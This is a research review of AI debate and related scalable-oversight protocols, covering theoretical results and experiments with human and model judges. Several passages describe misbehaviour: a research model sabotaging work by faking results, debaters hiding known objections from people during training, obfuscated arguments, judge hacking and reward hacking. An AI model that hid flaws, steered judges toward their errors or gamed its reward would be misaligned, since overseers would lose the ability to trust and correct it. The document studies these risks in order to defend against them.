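The judge checks Alice's addition at each step and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 times 5, Bob wins. With a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 steps instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

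This example, a small version of one by Irving and colleagues, illustrates their main theoretical result. It concerns judges who work in polynomial time, meaning that their effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. When shown one answer and its supporting evidence, such a judge can settle the questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If two debaters play optimally before the same judge, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

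Optimal play is a very strong assumption. Bob can choose the right half only because he knows the correct counts, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the judge reliably judges the last step correctly, but people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

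### Moving a forecast of human belief

In Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model forecasts what a person will believe at the end of the process. A second model, the critic, produces whatever argument would move that forecast most.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the forecaster predicts that the person will end up 80% confident that it is. The objector points out that the steel failed a test, and the forecast falls to 30%. The objector's reward depends on the size of this change. It then adds that the testing machine was faulty, which raises the forecast to 75% and earns another reward. The process settles when the forecasts stop changing because the forecaster already accounts for anything the objector could add. The person then reads the arguments and gives an opinion, which developers use to train the forecaster. They keep the forecaster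 and discard the objector.

The name comes from an analogy with betting markets. A trader who can influence an event makes money by pushing its probability away from the market price. If the price doesn't change despite such traders, it must already reflect whatever they could do. Here the traders' actions are arguments, and the price is the forecast of the person's belief.

The objector therefore gets no reward for finding a flaw unless the flaw would change the person's mind, and the forecaster must predict when it would. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, models were bad at predicting how people responded to comments, but unlike Hubinger's proposed forecaster, they were not specially trained to do so. Even a perfect forecaster would only show what people end up believing. Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a false answer if people find false arguments more convincing. He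 hopes to prevent this by letting the objector question a saved copy of the model that made an earlier argument. Exposing a lie would change the forecast, so the objector would be rewarded for it.

He also wants the objector to care only about its next argument, because an objector that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to systems of several language models, allows for agents that can't see past information, so that they can't scheme over many rounds.

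Market making may also need longer arguments than debate. Suppose a person has to learn the sum of a thousand numbers but can check only one addition. In a debate, Alice states the sums of both halves, Bob disputes one, and they repeat this on the disputed half, so ten steps are enough. In market making, there is no opponent whose silence would give the person a reason to trust an unchecked sum. The person could accept the forecaster's own answers for the two halves, but wrong answers can support each other. For instance, "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" each follow from the other.

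### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest critic can lose a debate even when it knows that its opponent is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob, the critic, can't tell which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right. Even if he picks the right one, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

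This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Bob could count the primes below 16 himself, so that example didn't have this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments. Such arguments undermine the claim that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, because Bob has to know where Alice's argument fails and she doesn't.

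### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make the debater write out its entire argument, in steps small enough for people to check, before the critic replies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win without much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The critic has to go through the argument and name one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step.

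Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model explains why it includes or excludes each study. It might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters judge the study. The model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise the critic wins.

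The number of human answers needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors, not on the length of the argument. Let K be the maximum change in the probability of the final answer, relative to a change in the probabilities of individual human judgments. The number of answers grows with K². If the argument has T steps and K reaches about √T, the method no longer needs fewer human answers than checking every step.

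The number of human answers the protocol requires stays constant, but it can be large. For K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Proofs often use bigger constants than practice would need, and a single answer would be enough if people always answered the same question the same way. Still, the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters would be enough.

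The method also requires that a complete, checkable argument exists and that the models can write it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that very capable systems may reach conclusions for which nobody could write such an argument at a manageable length. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, but Pohl and colleagues found that the models they tested lacked this ability.

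### Giving probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter arguments but changes what the critic does. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, as Alice did with her ten ranges. The estimator gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claims that support it, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns rewards by correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will conflict with one another and, at the end, with the human judgment.

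In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice may pick a range that contains no factor and correctly say that 90% is too low, but the error is only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, the estimator can assign each part 99%, which reduces the error to 1 point, so her obfuscation earns very little reward. The estimator can also assign her original claim a low probability, and she then loses the reward she would have received for a high one.

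Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable. They also proved that an honest estimator can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from gaining, even when the argument is obfuscated or unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, 40ε of them are wrong on average, so the probability that 10 or more are wrong is at most 40ε/10, or 4ε, which gives ρ = 4. An argument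 with 40 steps that all have to be right can have ρ = 40, since a single mistake can change the conclusion.

The estimator can defeat a delicate argument, true or false, by assigning slightly lower probabilities to many of its steps. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. This could happen often. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI expects most real problems to include at least one unstable step. For example, if a model misinterprets the question, all the evidence it then collects may be useless.

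The guarantees also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so the 60 drug studies could not all be parts of one step. An honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1, so the advantage of honesty might be hard to detect in training.

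The theory is still changing. Three of the authors found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and corrected it in a 2026 revision by redefining stability.

The new critic's job is also further from what human critics do, because it can rate a claim 60% likely without giving a reason against it. UK AISI points out that the protocol drops the counterarguments of the 2018 game, and lists restoring them as an open problem. The estimate would help someone decide whether to accept an answer, but it would be little help to a programmer looking for the fault in some code.

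### A safety case with a simulated judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps twelve hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

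1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this way give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if a debater avoids trying a strong objection during training so that training never reinforces it. A model might do this to hide the objection from people. Critics could therefore still stay silent about known flaws after debate training. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they don't think the sketch can currently support a strong argument for safety.

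The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough. That input may be simulated. In the version UK AISI posted online, the judge is a model that imitates human judgment, which could be the average judgment of several people. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training such a judge, because people wouldn't have time to judge every debate.

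One objection is that debate may push a simulated judge into situations where it is unreliable. A judge can be accurate on ordinary questions but wrong on a few strange ones, and training rewards a debater for steering the debate toward those. Suppose an argument could lead to any of 1,000 questions, and the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong about each. There is then a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one, and a debater that can find that question may win with a false answer.

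Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments and choose a field in which they expect people to have less systematic bias. They also require reliability over the questions that judges will actually face, not over human judgments in general. This is the right condition, but it is hard to test in advance because the debaters' strategies help determine which questions come up. Irving and colleagues suggested showing the same debates to people and to the simulated judge to see how closely they agree. Developers would have to repeat this comparison as the debaters changed.

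Agreeing with people isn't enough if people are wrong too. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, but according to UK AISI's research agenda, human biases are highly correlated across judges, so a majority may share the same mistake. The agenda lists as an open problem whether the estimator could block questions that exploit such biases. As Zhang and colleagues observe, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. The theorems therefore don't protect against mistakes in those judgments.

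### What people still have to judge

All these proposals use human judgment, but they ask people different questions.

| Method | What people judge | How often during training |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Which debater gave the most true and useful information | Once per debate, or less often with a simulated judge |
| Market making | How likely the answer is, after reading the arguments | Once, at the end of each series of arguments |
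| Doubly-efficient debate | The one step that the critic disputes | A number of times that doesn't grow with the argument's length |
| Prover-estimator debate | The last claim the prover selects | Once per debate |

Recent theory suggests that judges might need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob names a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results it depends on. For a computation with m steps, this takes log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper also proves that the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the size of the question for every problem debate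 can efficiently decide, including all of PSPACE.

This proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody has shown that debates between real language models can be judged from so few bits. Counting bits also doesn't measure how much work a human judgment takes. About 20 of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, and what remains is a trivial piece of logic. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw can take an expert hours, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such judgments would affect the total.

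Once training ends, most of the proposals don't require people to judge individual answers. In the 2018 design, the trained model can answer the question without a debate, and market making keeps only the forecaster. Doubly-efficient debate still uses the critic but needs no human feedback. Users trust the answer unless the critic reports a flaw. In the safety case sketch, debates continue during use, and the company accepts the model's research paper only if it passes every debate in a series. People still choose the research questions and decide which settings can tolerate some mistakes.

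## Do objections from models help human judges find the right answer?

The debate proposals depend on people being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Researchers began testing this in 2022 with questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues summarise the early results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters use a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

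*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar arrangement, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing about science-fiction stories. Debate helped here too, and people judged better than models. The human judges were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

### Evidence or criticism

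These gains are hard to interpret when the judge can't see the text being debated. For example, the question might be whether the captain in a story knew that his ship was damaged. If one debater quotes a line in which the captain reads the damage report, the judge can answer correctly without weighing any objection, and a search tool that displayed the line would have helped just as much.

Debate can beat consultancy even when nobody criticises anything, because judges are more likely to see the key evidence. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time if they see the key line and 50% of the time if they don't. In a debate, the honest side always quotes it, so judges are right 90% of the time. A consultant quotes it only when defending the right answer, which is half the time, so judges are right 70% of the time. Debate wins by 20 points without any criticism. An experiment could separate the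 effect of the quotations from the effect of the arguments by giving some judges only the debaters' quotations.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments that didn't use a hidden text. The experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown models of embryos. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

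Participants first said whether they believed a general claim, in this case that supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, over three rounds with at most 100 words per turn. After reading it, they answered again. Other participants had a consultancy with a single copy instead of a debate.

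Among 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, a statistically significant change (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). Among 80 judges, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancies, which was not significant. A significant gain in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, and the gap between their final accuracies could be due to chance.

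In the debate group, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong changed to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong one. Accuracy started below 50%, so it would also have risen if the debate had confused everyone into guessing, but then about half of the 38 would have ended up with the wrong answer.

The size of the gain depends partly on how many judges started with a false general belief. The researchers aimed for about half, and when one group was too large they removed people from it at random. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with a true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with a false one, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. If four-fifths of judges had held the true belief, the same changes would have produced an average gain of about 12 points instead of 16.

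### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

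The 15.2% improvement that the paper's abstract reports for judges with mainstream beliefs is the difference in their final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after debates and fell by 7.5 after consultancies. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose by 7.0 points after debates and 5.0 after consultancies, and debate's final lead of 4.7 points could be due to chance.

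The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, at 62.0% compared with 64.2% in the debates. Their scepticism therefore can't have caused many of their mistakes, so the experiment is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false general belief. Carro and colleagues' experiment is a better test because its judges' false beliefs did lead to wrong answers.

### How an opponent helps

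The results of both studies imply how often people changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the reverse.

| Study and method | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

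People corrected their mistakes about as often without an opposing model as with one, but an opposing model made them less likely to give up right answers. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, where there was no second model to object as there is in a debate, judges who started out right gave in about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

At these rates, debate improves accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the judges start out wrong. If experts who were wrong 10% of the time gave up right answers as readily as these participants did, debate would make them less accurate. Experts are probably more stubborn, but neither study tested any.

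Some of the benefit may come from evidence rather than criticism. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite, and Claude Opus 4.5 knows far more about supersonic aircraft than most people. In the debate about the 1970s ban, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who had never heard of Concorde learned a decisive fact from this, if they believed it. The other copy argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist, and the judges had no source to check.

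### Confidence and related questions

Confidence was a poor guide to how much people had learned. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancies, which did not improve accuracy, and from 58 to 68 after debates. But after a debate, more confident judges were more often right. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all answers. Developers could therefore choose to act only on confident verdicts, but they would have to discard many others.

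Rahman and colleagues scored people's confidence by squared error, the way forecasts are scored. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so people were slightly better calibrated than that after a debate and clearly worse after a consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people apply what they learn to related questions. After reading about the 1970s ban, for instance, 89 participants answered a different question about supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers conclude that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same among people who answered the question they had read about. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be up to 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and 58.4%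 is not reliably better than guessing, so the result is consistent with anything from full transfer to none. The debaters also had instructions to argue from the general claim throughout, which would make transfer easier than in an ordinary debate.

### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker models without prompting them to hold particular beliefs, so these models' first answers reflect what they learned in training.

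| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma is a very small model, and its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

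Most of the models had little room to improve, so the researchers also instructed them to hold general beliefs, half of them true and half false. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong for these results.

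Comparing models with people is also difficult. A debate can give a person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist the information they lack, but a model instructed to doubt this already has that information. The model was also instructed to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so its verdict may reflect how it resolved two conflicting instructions.

### When the model is usually right

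The table implies that people would have done much better by asking almost any of the weaker models these questions than by judging a debate between two copies of a stronger one. Asking a model directly is not a solution if it might be lying, but the result raises the question of whether human judges add anything when the model is usually right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people. Each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model. The model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants only talked to the model. The others first read its arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

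After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions (37.5%) the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. But people rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, and there were three times as many right answers as wrong ones. At these rates, human checking improves accuracy only if the model is wrong on about a third of the questions or more, so it will become harder to justify as models improve.

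Reading both arguments brought no significant overall benefit, but it did make people more cautious. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically have moved to 74% after reading both arguments, and to 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it fits the debate experiments, where an opponent mainly protected people from persuasive mistakes. Cases where the model is wrong also matter most for safety, because a rare error by a trusted system may do more damage than many needless doubts.

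In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning first. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75%.

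After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such errors partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who has read a fluent explanation knows what to search for and may stop once they find it. A critic's objection would at least give them something else to look for, although GPT-4's own list of checks wasn't enough.

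In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

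### Steering a judge towards mistakes

None of the debaters in these experiments had trained against its judges. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argued in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable if judges make systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards those errors. Winning this way is called judge hacking.

If most people find a claim more believable when it comes with a precise figure, a model defending an unsafe bridge could win by saying that the risk of collapse is 0.0137% a year. It can learn to do this without any knowledge of psychology, because training will favor precise figures if debaters who use them win more often. The other debater can object that the figure has no basis, but this works only if the judge gives more weight to the objection than to the figure's precision.

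UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving, suggests defending against such errors by letting the critic overrule the human answer on a small share of questions, say 1%. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would hold even if any 1% of the human answers were wrong. An argument can succeed if it has several independent supports, but not if it depends on one peculiar judgment.

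Irving points out that a 1% error rate on ordinary questions would not be enough, because trained debaters could fill their debates with the questions that people get wrong. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate without right answers to compare with. He also worried that a critic could use its whole allowance on one case. The judgments about a single bridge might be far less than 1% of all human judgments, so the critic could overrule all of them and defeat a correct argument. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. He also suggested that developers could raise the allowance until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

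### Debate by jury

Voudouris proposes that several people judge each debate. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong only 21.6% of the time. But if a debater finds an argument that fools 60% of people, a majority of three judges will be wrong 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding judges therefore removes errors peculiar to individuals, but makes the majority almost certain to share any error that most people make.

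Carro and colleagues' voting results show both effects on a small scale. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. By simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in any of the experiments. The final difference between the two methods is only two groups out of 72, so it is weak evidence for weighting votes.

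When most members of a group held a true general belief, the group's majority vote was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.2% for individual judges with a true belief in the main debate experiment. When most members held a false belief, the majority vote was right 41.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for individuals with a false belief. Voting seems to have helped when most judges had the right background, but not to have corrected a shared misconception. The groups were hypothetical, and the debaters had not been trained to look for errors that judges share, as Voudouris worries they could be.

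Letting judges talk to one another didn't make them more accurate. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of models had similar trouble. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer during discussion. When the panel had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from five models, but the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of varying personas.

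*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, gives a formula for how much a larger panel can help. If K judges each err with probability ε and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K. With ρ = 0, three judges have a third of the variance of a single judge. With ρ = 0.5, they have two-thirds, and no number of judges can reduce it below half. In practice, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

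### A human critic in the model's place

Carro, Rahman and Recchia and their colleagues all compared a model's objections with no objections, or with fewer. None of them replaced the model with a human critic, so we can't tell from their results whether a person would have been better or worse at helping judges keep their right answers.

One of Carro and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. After reading a debate, 105 people discussed it with two models, each instructed to defend one of the statements. The participants didn't know what they were talking to. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, while the accuracy of people who discussed a debate with other people stayed at about 62–63%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with models, because the models argued for assigned, opposing sides, while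 the people said what they thought and often agreed.

Michael and colleagues' experiment had both human and GPT-4 debaters, but GPT-4 is a much weaker debater than current models, and all the debates were about a text that the judges couldn't see. A cleaner experiment would replace the model on one side of each debate with a human expert, keeping the same questions and similar judges. Carro and colleagues' format would suit this well because its limit of 100 words per turn would remove much of the advantage that models had over champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

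## Can one model's objection correct another model's judgment?

Developers who train a model on millions of answers can't have a person judge each one, so the judge in a debate would often be another model. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to model judges, the arguments helped some judges but badly misled a very small model.

Early results were also discouraging. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate brought little or no gain over consultancy when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Such a judge already has all the evidence, so the critic has to help it reason rather than just quote a decisive line.

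### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic's objections can correct a weaker judge's judgment, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The same strong model played both proposer and critic in each debate, and the judge saw the problem as well as the arguments.

If 70 out of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate but detects no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score is 2h/(2h + e), where h is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labels correctly and e is the number of answers of either kind that it labels incorrectly. The judge that approves everything scores 140/170, or 82%, on right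 answers and 0% on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
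| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the experiments were large enough to make a gain of more than 3 to 5 points unlikely. Differences in problem-solving ability don't explain why some pairs benefited. The debater's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than the judge's in the first pair and 8.7 points higher in the gpt-oss pair, but only the first pair gained much from debate.

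In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong answers the more important error to prevent, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Some of the benefit came from critics that agreed with the answer. Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers when it saw only the answer. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, its approval rate rose by 33.3 percentage points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

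### When the judge can use an objection

Elasky and colleagues concluded that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust.

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also did less of their own checking with a critic. When Qwen3-4B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 61–67% of cases without a critic and 25–53% with one, and gpt-oss-20B's checking fell even further. The judges that benefited did their own checking for at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The one exception was Gemini 3 Flash, at 78% when it saw only the answer.

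The two conditions held together in three pairs and failed together in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. A judge that is right 70% of the time could reach 85% just by copying the verdicts of a critic that is right 85% of the time. Checking matters more if the critic might be careless or dishonest, since a judge that copies verdicts also copies mistakes. The judges that benefited scored within 3 points of the critic, so even with checking they did not do much better than the critic.

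These critics had no incentive to mislead. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter objected that the method was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. A reply, apparently from the researchers, agreed that it was not adversarial. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a second opinion, but not that it can resist a critic that is trying to win.

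How much a critic helps also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Both judges scored about 83–84% after debates, but after consultancies the stronger judge scored 81% and the weaker one 69%. The gain shrank because the stronger judge already had an ability that the critic had been supplying to the weaker one.

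Part of the original gain also came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Without a critic, these instructions seem to have led Qwen3.5-35B to overrule correct answers. A simpler prompt raised its score after consultancies to 77% and reduced debate's gain to 7.3 points, the low end of the 7 to 16 points that Elasky and colleagues report. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

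### Why one critique was enough

Judges in the pairs that benefited gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. The opening statement often contained something the judge could check, such as an input on which a program failed or an example grid that broke the proposed rule, so there was little left to argue about.

A critic was more useful than a second consultant. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, using two independent consultants made no detectable difference to Qwen3.5-35B's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points. The benefit of debate on these problems therefore didn't come only from using more computation or giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure that uses less computation than debate, in which one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge sees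 both.

The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so the researchers could not fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

An unreliable answer key can make a judge seem less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment by the same team on a different set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of answers labelled wrong after debates, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates covering a range, including both endpoints. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved, but the official test required nine. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140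 tasks.

### Training against a judge

Elasky and colleagues did not use the judges' verdicts for training, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Training gives a model many chances to discover what its judge wrongly accepts. Earning more reward this way without getting better at the task is called reward hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that small models trained without a critic got judges to accept more of their answers, while the models' accuracy stayed flat or fell.

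In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate about stories that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training without this restriction on the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.

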